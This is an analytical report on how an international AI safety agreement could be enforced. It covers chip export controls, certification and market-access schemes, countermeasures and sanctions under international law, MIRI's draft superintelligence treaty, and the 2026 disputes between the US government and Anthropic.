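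Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add countries. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in deals among preapproved entities. If a government tolerates evasion, Commerce may also respond with import restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister had already said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

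The rule may be most vulnerable under American law. BIS had asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act to give it this power, and Congress has not done so. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for everything in the rule. An American court could strike down part of it without considering Malaysia's sovereignty.

China objected the next day. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and said it would take countermeasures to protect China's sovereignty and security if Washington persisted. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" that interfered in China's trade with other countries. His complaint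 about jurisdiction has some merit, although China's own rare-earth rule made a similar claim to jurisdiction abroad.

China also controls materials that chipmakers need. After it suspended its rare-earth restrictions in late 2025, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended controls to firms at least half owned by companies on US restricted lists (Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* (2025)). After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times quoted the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought China should not reimpose the restrictions yet because doing so would wreck the trade truce. Each government can hurt the other's industry, which makes both cautious but also lets them use the controls as bargaining chips. An AI safety rule that relied on these controls could therefore be lost in a deal over minerals.

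### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the United States used export controls against one of its own companies. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", including the company's own foreign employees. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) recounts that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

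The order came within about a day of the complaint that prompted it. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the findings. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in March after the company sought limits on the use of its models. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but his argument does not depend on it.

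Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. It is unsettled whether they apply to a hosted model, because a foreign user sends questions to an American server and gets answers back, but the software never leaves. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers.

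For companies and agencies in other countries, the models stopped working. Their governments had no vote on the decision, and users in allied countries lost access along with everybody else. A country that had built Fable 5 into its public services would have learned that a letter from one foreign minister could switch them off. This gives countries a strong reason to prefer open weights or a domestic model, even a less capable one.

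The episode also weakens the argument that governments are too slow to restrain frontier developers. The United States stopped worldwide use of a leading model in a day, although it had taken years to write detailed rules for its chemical companies. But it acted on a suspicion, without a published test, and no other state could have compelled it to act. Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with defined emergency powers, protection against industry capture, and a route to mutual recognition with allies. Such an agency would make it easier for the United States to keep a treaty promise because officials would have a procedure to follow, though the treaty would still have to require them to use it.

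### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, a group of researchers proposed stopping the training of new frontier models worldwide by changing which chips factories make. Three members, all professors at Berkeley, described this "hardwired pause" in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only inference chips, which run finished models. Some of these would have an approved model's design and weights built into their circuits and could run only that model. Countries would phase out the older chips as the new ones arrived. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research in "internationally governed scientific preserves".

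The plan depends on the industry being concentrated. The professors estimate that training a model significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A cheater would have to collect the chips and convince everyone that they were being used for something else, such as answering customers' questions. Controls on a few products, including ASML's machines and rare earths, would make cheating harder every year as old chips wore out. The professors think a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

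They acknowledge several ways it could fail. Somebody would have to count the existing training chips, and a bad count would leave a hidden stock. Inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. The developers of the approved models could become monopolists unless regulators restrained them. American and Chinese leaders might also lack the patience to keep cooperating, although the professors argue that each side would lose more from a collapse than it could gain from a brief advantage.

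Engineers also cannot rewrite a model built into a circuit, so a serious flaw could remain until the owner replaced the hardware, though software around the chip could block some misuse. Approving a model requires judging that it is safe, which no method can yet do with certainty. Countries that host chip suppliers would give up much of their most profitable trade, and countries without a leading AI company would depend on someone else's approved models. Above all, the United States and China would have to consent before production stops. The plan would make a treaty easier to enforce by moving most of the checking to a few factories, but countries would still need a treaty.

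### How the hold weakens

Chips are small and valuable, which makes them much easier to smuggle than lithography machines. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At 10^15 operations a second each, 140,000 chips in one place could reach 10^26 FLOP in just over a week, though real clusters are slower and smuggled chips are usually scattered. American officials are examining Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, over suspected smuggling.

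Companies can also get around chip controls by placing fraudulent orders. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made component inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after TSMC had cut Huawei off. TSMC reportedly traced the design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied working with Huawei. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring manufacturers to get a licence for advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer.

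China is also building its own supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without ASML's most advanced machines. These chips are less efficient and China makes too few of them, but denying Chinese companies foreign chips gives them a reason to buy local ones. BIS tried to limit this market in May 2025 by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules, because their production may have involved American technology (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). But BIS has little power over a Chinese company that uses Chinese chips in China.

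Efficiency gains may be the most lasting threat to chip controls. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. If that continued for three years, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^24. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on only 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American export limits. Better algorithms also help companies with many chips, so controls can still keep a rival behind, but they are much worse at keeping a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands, which is what a safety treaty would need.

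None of these controls restrains the country that imposes them. An American developer can train a model of any size at home without a BIS licence. The November rule that tightened restrictions on remote access also removed a control on exporting model weights, which the previous administration had adopted and the current one had never enforced. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the controls are meant to keep American companies ahead, even if they also improve safety.

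### Belfield's treaty built on chips

Belfield proposes using the same leverage in a reciprocal bargain. Each state would require risk assessments before frontier training runs, followed by data centre audits and independent safety tests. An International AI Agency would check the national systems. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Governments could likewise allow only companies that submit to oversight to gather enough chips for a frontier run.

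Withholding chips has advantages over fines and blocked websites. The sanction comes before the dangerous act and falls directly on the state or company that refuses oversight. It also keeps working after a state joins, because chips become outdated within a few years and members would need new ones. A country that left a chip treaty would have a stock of ageing hardware, whereas a country that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty could keep the enrichment skills it had gained.

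Suppose Company X plans to avoid the example agreement by training in State D, which never joined. State A is home to the leading chip designer, and State C makes the machines that print the chips. A can refuse export licenses for the 10,000 chips X needs, even though D has broken no promise and A's inspectors cannot enter D. If D already has the chips, A can withhold replacements, but the first training run would probably finish before that mattered. Enforcement is much harder if A wants X to succeed. C could then stop selling machines to the factories that supply A, but the machines already there would keep printing chips for years.

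That weakness matters because the United States is in A's position. Belfield's bargain gives importers a reason to regulate, but a state that controls the supply needs a different one. Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese restrictions could in theory put pressure on Washington, but all three countries depend on American military protection and technology. China can make some of its own chips and would be unlikely to accept a certificate that its main rival could influence. The bargain therefore gives the strongest incentive to countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which want chips but do not currently train frontier models.

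Belfield's agreement also depends on suppliers keeping their commitments. A country that accepted inspections in exchange for chips would want assurance that Washington would not cut off its supply over an unrelated dispute, and it would find little in the record since 2025. Taiwan's status adds a legal problem, because its factories would be central to any agreement, but most governments do not recognise it as a state and China claims it. Partial precedents include Taiwan's membership of the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory and the IAEA's inspections of its nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States.

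Belfield acknowledges that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped improving performance, if developers could spread them across many sites, or if algorithms improved greatly. The last is already happening to some degree. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, so the governments of chip-making countries would have to start while they still have strong control over the chips.

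## What other states can do when a government does not enforce

Chip controls put little pressure on the country that controls the chips. If that country joins an AI agreement but lets its own developers break it, the other parties have to rely on the ordinary remedies of international law, which range from a diplomatic complaint to war. Governments aim almost all of these remedies at the country, because it made the promise. They affect a developer only if its government gives in or the measures happen to affect the developer's own trade.

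### Complaints and courts

A wronged state normally begins by telling the other government what that government did wrong and asking it to stop. If talks fail, the two can agree on arbitration, in which they choose the judges and promise to accept the ruling. Like the International Court of Justice, arbitrators can hear a case only if both states consent, either in advance or for that dispute.

A state can also withdraw its advance consent. Mexico won its 2004 case about José Ernesto Medellín and the other Mexican prisoners under an optional protocol that gave the Court jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew from the protocol in March 2005. In 2018 Iran used a 1955 friendship treaty to challenge American sanctions. On 3 October the Court ordered the United States to stop obstructing trade in medicine and food, and that day the secretary of state announced that the United States would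 end the treaty. Neither withdrawal cancelled the case that prompted it, but each made later cases against the United States harder to bring.

A state that wins its case may still be unable to enforce the judgment. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, it can ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but in October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for US compliance with the *Nicaragua* ruling. The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives a winning government a stronger remedy, the right to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. But the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing government can stall a ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

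### Suspending the bargain

The Vienna Convention lets states suspend a treaty in response to a material breach, meaning the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has many parties, the others can suspend it by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the state that committed the breach. In treaties such as disarmament agreements, where one party's breach radically changes every party's position, each of the others may suspend its own obligations.

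A state can respond to another's violation by suspending its own obligations. The United States did this in February 2019, when it accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and suspended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty ended six months later, leaving both countries free to build the missiles. An AI treaty would have the same weakness. If one government tolerates an untested training run and another responds by suspending its own testing rule, developers in both countries will be unsupervised.

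Drafters can give members benefits that the others can withdraw without loosening any safety rule, such as chip supplies or access to shared test results. Governments can also retaliate in ways that break no law, such as refusing visas, ending aid or declining to sell chips. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it does not require proof of a breach.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure goes further than retorsion because it breaks a duty that the wronged state owes to the other one. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set the conditions:

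| Article | Condition | Consequence in an AI dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | The measure must target the responsible state, aim to make it comply and be reversible as far as possible | A tariff is easier to justify than the destruction of a data centre |
| 50 | No force, no breach of fundamental human rights, no interference with embassies | Bombing a data centre cannot qualify |
| 51 | The measure must be proportionate to the injury | This is hard to judge if the untested model has harmed nobody yet |
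| 52 | The wronged state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer talks, except for urgent steps to protect its rights | A training run may finish while the governments are talking |
| 53 | The measure must end once the other state complies | It cannot serve as lasting punishment |
| 54 | The articles leave open whether states that are not injured may act | Allies of the wronged state run a legal risk if they join in |

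The target state must also have broken international law itself. A government that supervised its developers with due care generally has not done so, unless the treaty made it responsible for the result.

A 1978 airline dispute shows how these rules work. Pan Am began flying from the American west coast to Paris with a change to a smaller plane in London. France said that its air agreement with the United States did not allow the change. In May, French police surrounded a Pan Am plane at Orly airport, and it flew back to London with its passengers still on board. The American regulator prepared to stop Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles, but the governments agreed to arbitrate before the ban took effect. The arbitrators sided with the United States on the change of planes and found the planned ban not clearly disproportionate. Each government had put pressure on the other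 through an airline, although the dispute was about the governments' own treaty rights.

A company harmed by a countermeasure against its home state can sometimes claim compensation. In 2002 Mexico put a 20 percent tax on soft drinks that contained corn syrup, and later defended it as a countermeasure in a sugar dispute with the United States. Three American companies that produced or supplied the syrup brought claims under the North American trade agreement. All three tribunals rejected Mexico's defence, and two of them reasoned that a measure against the United States could not cancel the investors' own rights. Mexico owed the companies more than $160 million in total. A government that closed a foreign developer's data centre to punish the developer's home state could also owe compensation if an investment treaty protected the developer.

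An untested training run may injure no particular country, so enforcement may depend on whether uninjured states can take countermeasures. The International Law Commission left that question open in Article 54 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility because it found too little state practice to answer it. Since then, Western governments that Russia had not attacked have frozen about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves over the invasion of Ukraine. The freeze supports a right for uninjured states to take countermeasures, although some of those governments avoid calling it one. Negotiators could settle the question for AI by writing into an agreement that every party counts as injured when another lets a company skip a required test.

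### The Security Council, the veto and force

The Security Council can order every UN member under Chapter VII to cut trade with a country that threatens peace, and such an order overrides the members' other treaties. It can also name companies and require all states to freeze their assets, although national officials still carry out the freeze.

A UN Security Council decision needs nine of 15 votes, and Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States can block it by voting against it. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on Chapter VII measures such as sanctions. The United States or China could therefore veto sanctions against itself, and no coalition of other states could legally override the veto. The General Assembly has met to debate each veto since 2022, but it can only recommend sanctions.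 The Council could act quickly against a smaller country that hosts a rogue developer, as long as no permanent member protects that country.

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids the use of force, with exceptions for action that the Council authorises and for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, but very few accept force against a danger that may only appear later. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and argued that it had to prevent an Iraqi bomb. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. A company's training run is even further from an armed attack than an unfinished reactor was.

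### Iran from 2003 to 2025

Governments used nearly all of these responses against Iran's nuclear programme. After inspectors confirmed secret nuclear work, Britain, France and Germany negotiated a pause in enrichment, which broke down in 2005. The IAEA's board found that September that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, and reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions in four resolutions between December 2006 and June 2010. Russia and China voted for all four after softening them. Iran still expanded from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

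Some governments also imposed stronger sanctions outside the Security Council. The United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they dealt with Iran, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. Under the July 2015 agreement, Iran cut its enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The agreement also prevented permanent members from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

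President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. France still supported the deal, and an EU regulation forbade European companies to obey the sanctions, but the French oil company Total pulled out of a $4.8 billion gas project in Iran because it could not risk losing American financing. Sanctions against Iran had thus reached a private company, which obeyed the country with the larger market instead of its own government.

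Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found it in breach, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day. American bombers joined the attack nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade. In September the UN sanctions returned under the special procedure, though Russia and China called the move invalid.

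Sanctions brought Iran to a deal, but only nine years after the UN first imposed them. Military force damaged the plants but left inspectors unable to monitor the nuclear material. Frontier AI developers would be easier to press in one respect, because they need foreign customers and banks, whereas Iran's enrichment programme belonged to the state and earned nothing abroad. But Iran had no veto in the UN Security Council, while the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, could each block sanctions there.

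### Trade rules that do not wait for the home state

All these responses begin after a government has failed. Some treaties instead specify in advance what the other members must do, so nobody has to gather support for punishment. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members had to ban imports of those chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Later they also banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid these bans by showing that it met the same limits. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

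The trade rules were not the only reason. Manufacturers had found substitutes, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to switch. But the trade rules still influence governments. Before the US Senate approved an amendment on a newer group of chemicals in September 2022, industry groups warned that American firms would lose foreign markets without it. The amendment's ban on trade with non-members only starts in 2033.

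The members of the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that factories had cleaned with them. In 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for the gas inside it, but a circuit board looks the same whatever the factory cleaned it with. They would have the same problem enforcing an import ban on goods designed with the help of an untested AI model.

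The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, applies the same idea to companies. It sets a minimum rate of 15 percent for groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose such a group earns a profit of €1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, which leaves €100 million uncollected. The low-tax country can charge the missing amount first, then the parent company's home state. If neither does, other countries where the group operates divide it according to their share of the group's staff and physical assets, weighted equally, so the group saves no money when its home state refuses to collect. A country with 30 percent of the staff and 10 percent of the assets could collect 20 percent, or €20 million.

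The United States never adopted the tax, and its Republican leaders objected to foreign governments collecting it from American firms. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have raised taxes on investors from countries that did so. The G7 governments conceded in June, and Congress dropped the provision. In January 2026 more than 145 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the back-up taxes for financial years starting in 2026 or later. These groups still owe the top-up tax that a country charges on profits earned on its own territory. The countries plan to review the arrangement by 2029.

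The tax rules survived for what a company does inside the taxing country but gave way for what it does elsewhere. An AI agreement would probably face the same pressure. The United States might tolerate a foreign country's rules on models sold there but punish any attempt to regulate training in Texas.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this design to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, if they have adopted the common standards and can enforce them. One version of the standards would require national licences for developers of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, firms that use large amounts of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI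 from uncertified countries and would not export chips to those countries.

The proposal mostly copies existing arrangements in aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization cannot punish a country that fails its audits, but the US Federal Aviation Administration restricts airlines from countries whose regulators fall short. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States, even if their own planes were safe. This gave the airlines a reason to press their government for a better regulator. In shipping, ports can detain vessels from a country that fails an audit.

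To strengthen enforcement, Trager and colleagues add the condition that a country would keep its certificate only if its own law imposed the trade restrictions. Normally each government hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this condition, the restrictions would apply by default, and a government would have to change the rules to spare a violator. However, if one large market left, others could follow, and the system might fall back to a voluntary version or collapse.

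They also argue that the trade limits would be lawful. WTO rules have an exception for national security and also allow measures that protect life or health. A panel reviewing such a measure would weigh the importance of its goal, how much it contributes to that goal, its effect on trade and whether a less restrictive measure was available. Agreed international standards would help on all four points. The main difficulty would be showing the measure's contribution, because a ban that customs officers cannot apply does little for safety.

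Trager (2026) updated the plan in *Foreign Affairs* in December. He sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now, and proposes a standards body that governments could create within months through a summit declaration. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 with a short paragraph in a communiqué. It has 40 members, and around 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards against money laundering. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators work, without inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks then avoid listed countries, because a mistake with a risky client can lead to billions in fines and the loss of access to dollars.

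The AI body would publish standards. For instance, countries must require developers to accept outside safety tests, and firms may let AI build its successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. The body would review national laws to see which countries had adopted the standards and use data from cloud companies to check compliance. Members could refuse AI services from listed countries and withhold supplies from them, such as Dutch lithography machines, German optics and South Korean memory. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

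A commentary in Fortune (2026) also argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control, because AI developers, like banks, are private firms using commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. This is a fair description of how companies sell AI, but it is less true of training the largest models, which still requires identifiable data centers.

The record of these bodies is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. They also report that yearly airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite far more passengers, though better aircraft explain much of the drop.

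A harder problem is that powerful countries can escape listing. In 2016 the FATF's evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on identifying companies' real owners, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. The black list consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The system gets much of its force from banks' fear of losing access to dollars, so it works best against countries that need the American market. For AI, the United States would be both the country most in need of supervision and the one with the most power to punish others.

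### A market shared by middle powers

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who propose that middle powers act first, without the two leading powers. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and agree on red lines for frontier models in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

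The EU's AI Act already attaches conditions to market access. The new element would be many countries doing so together, which matters because a developer can give up one market more easily than ten. This is legally the simplest of the designs, because each government would regulate sales on its own territory and would need nobody's consent. The obstacle is political, because most middle powers would be threatening to refuse a service that they cannot replace. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU about 5 percent. The coalition might also give way to American threats, as the coalition of more than 130 countries behind the tax agreement did.

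### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The most forceful proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It has published two similar drafts. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published that November, would put the United States and China in charge and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1.

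Both drafts treat countries outside the treaty as the main gap. The November version estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It therefore aims its export controls mainly at non-members, followed by sanctions and, if those fail, other means of disrupting the work. The annotated draft states that only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

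Its Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against any state or private group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or about to try. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. They must be a necessary, proportionate last resort, except in emergencies, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate, and a 15-member council reviews each action afterwards. A state can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and Article XII still applies to it after it leaves.

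These clauses run into several rules of international law:

- A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it. Members may refuse to sell chips to outsiders, but they gain no right to take chips that an outsider already owns.
- The draft invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter and says that this may require acting first. A training run is not an armed attack, and the Council's response to the Osirak strike shows how governments have received that argument.
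- The Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and most lawyers consider the ban on aggression so basic that a treaty contradicting it is void. Members can consent to some intervention on their own soil, as African Union members did for genocide and war crimes, but a non-member has consented to nothing.

The annotated draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A company could therefore expose its country to attack by training a model without the government's knowledge. Under the ordinary law, the government would be responsible only for its own lack of care.

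The institute concedes in *If Anyone Builds It* that its writers are "not well-versed in international law" and that experts would have to review any real text. It defends Article XII on practical grounds, arguing that states will act against a threat to their survival regardless of a treaty's terms, and that similar agreements leave the threat to act unstated. Stating it openly makes the deterrent clearer and lets the drafters add limits, such as the public statement and the later review.

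The strikes on Iran, which the draft cites as a precedent, support the prediction that states will use force. They give less support to the hope that force will settle the matter, since they left the uranium unaccounted for. The other precedents include the Security Council's powers, which individual states do not have, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, whose legality Russia and China disputed. A review after a strike also cannot restore a data centre bombed by mistake.

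The Security Council would offer a better legal route if Washington and Beijing agreed that superintelligence threatens everyone, as the draft treaty assumes. If the other permanent members went along, the Council could order all states to observe the chip limits and authorise force against a state that refused. Article XII would then matter mainly between the great powers, where the veto would still block the Council and a strike on a data centre could start a nuclear war.

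### What a home state gains and loses

Suppose State A stops enforcing the example agreement against Company X (all figures here are invented). X sells services worth €40 billion a year: €16 billion in A, €1 billion in State C and €23 billion in other countries. By skipping the outside test, X releases its new model three months earlier and earns an extra €4 billion. A's government counts half of X's sales as a benefit to the country, through wages, taxes and profits, so the early release is worth €2 billion to A. The government may also value the security benefit of a three-month lead over a rival power at €10 billion. Other states respond by closing their markets to X for a year.

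| Who closes its market | X's lost sales | A's loss | A's net result, counting only money | A's net result, counting the lead as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | €1 billion | €0.5 billion | +€1.5 billion | +€11.5 billion |
| A group of middle powers | €12 billion | €6 billion | −€4 billion | +€6 billion |
| Every foreign market | €24 billion | €12 billion | −€10 billion | 0 |

C cannot change A's decision alone, but a group of states that buys more than €4 billion of X's services a year could do so if A cares only about money and the group keeps its markets closed for the full year. If the middle powers reopened their markets after three months, once X had passed the test, A would lose only €1.5 billion and would still gain overall. The group would also bear losses of its own, because its citizens would go without the model and A could threaten tariffs. If A values the lead at €10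 billion, even a boycott by every foreign market would only cancel out its gain. In that case, A would have a stronger reason to enforce the rule if it could be sure that its rival was doing the same.

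## Whether AI companies have become too powerful for states to control

The calculation for State A assumes that A could stop Company X if it wanted to. Scholars disagree about whether governments still have that power over the largest AI companies. If governments have lost it, a treaty would fail even if every party intended to comply. Much of the disagreement arises because scholars have different states and companies in mind.

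### The case that companies have escaped

Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, calls the leading AI firms "digital warlords" because they control things that governments need and decide for themselves who gets them. Nvidia supplies 92 percent of the graphics chips in data centres, by the estimate he cites, and TSMC accounts for 65 percent of contract chipmakers' output. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the programming system that most AI developers use, so its technical choices work like rules for the whole industry. OpenAI likewise sets terms of use that apply wherever it sells.

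In Weymouth's account, international economic law offers governments little help. The World Trade Organization's agreements restrain states, not firms, and their division of trade into goods and services does not suit products such as a robot that runs on a language model. Tax rules assume that a company earns its profits where it physically makes things. Governments therefore act alone, with export controls and bans on foreign apps, or form "techno-blocs", in which some states and companies share chips, energy, money and markets and exclude others. The United Arab Emirates, for example, adopted American security standards and offered finance and cheap energy in exchange for Nvidia's chips. Weymouth expects these blocs to leave a few states and firms in control of the most advanced AI, and everyone else with "more limited sovereignty".

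His evidence supports that prediction better than it supports the word "warlords". He says that these firms operate outside domestic regulation, yet Nvidia and TSMC stopped selling their best chips to Chinese buyers when Washington told them to. He also lists DeepSeek, though he describes how Beijing makes private technology firms follow national priorities. A company that has to give up sales in one of its largest markets on its government's orders is not beyond that government's control, though it may still be beyond the control of other governments.

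### The case that states still decide

Daugirdas wrote for a symposium that asked whether corporations and algorithms were the new sovereigns, and she answered no. States can let private actors into global governance and later push them out or take them over. Accountants from ten countries founded a private board to write financial reporting standards. By 2010 more than 100 countries had adopted its standards, and critics complained that it represented only commercial interests. Governments responded by setting up a Monitoring Board to oversee it. In the United States, private plaintiffs used an old statute for decades to sue over human rights abuses abroad, until the Supreme Court all but ended the practice in 2013.

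On AI, she cites a World Trade Organization count showing that the number of economies with at least one AI-related intellectual property policy rose from 41 in 2017 to 140 in 2024. That is weak evidence of control, because a government can adopt a policy without being able to make a foreign developer obey it. Most of her other examples concern access to international bodies, which a company does not need in order to train a model. Her claim is also about states as a group, and Washington's ability to shut a company out does not help a government that has no such company of its own and depends on its products.

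Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue that companies can gain power without states losing it. They identify four types of relationship between companies and states and give a case for each. The last column of the table applies their cases to a treaty.

| Relationship | Their case | Bearing on a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A company weakens a state | Russian operators used Meta's platforms to interfere in American elections | The company may not have intended the harm, so blame is hard to fix |
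| A state weakens a company | The EU's digital laws, with audits and large fines | Works for what the company sells in the EU |
| A company strengthens a state | DeepSeek censors political topics and supplies Chinese public services | A government that relies on a developer has less reason to restrict it |
| A state strengthens a company | The Trump administration repealed safety rules and promoted Stargate, a data centre venture of up to $500 billion | A home state may shield the firms it is promoting |

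Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they cannot measure power and that they studied only the largest players. They also think the apparent loss of state power may be a delay while governments adapt. Their framework explains little by itself because it allows for every outcome, but it is useful for examining what states and companies need from each other. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic tested what each needed from the other.

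### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company. The agreement allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

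In autumn 2025 the US defence department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei in person and told him that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to force Anthropic to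 supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

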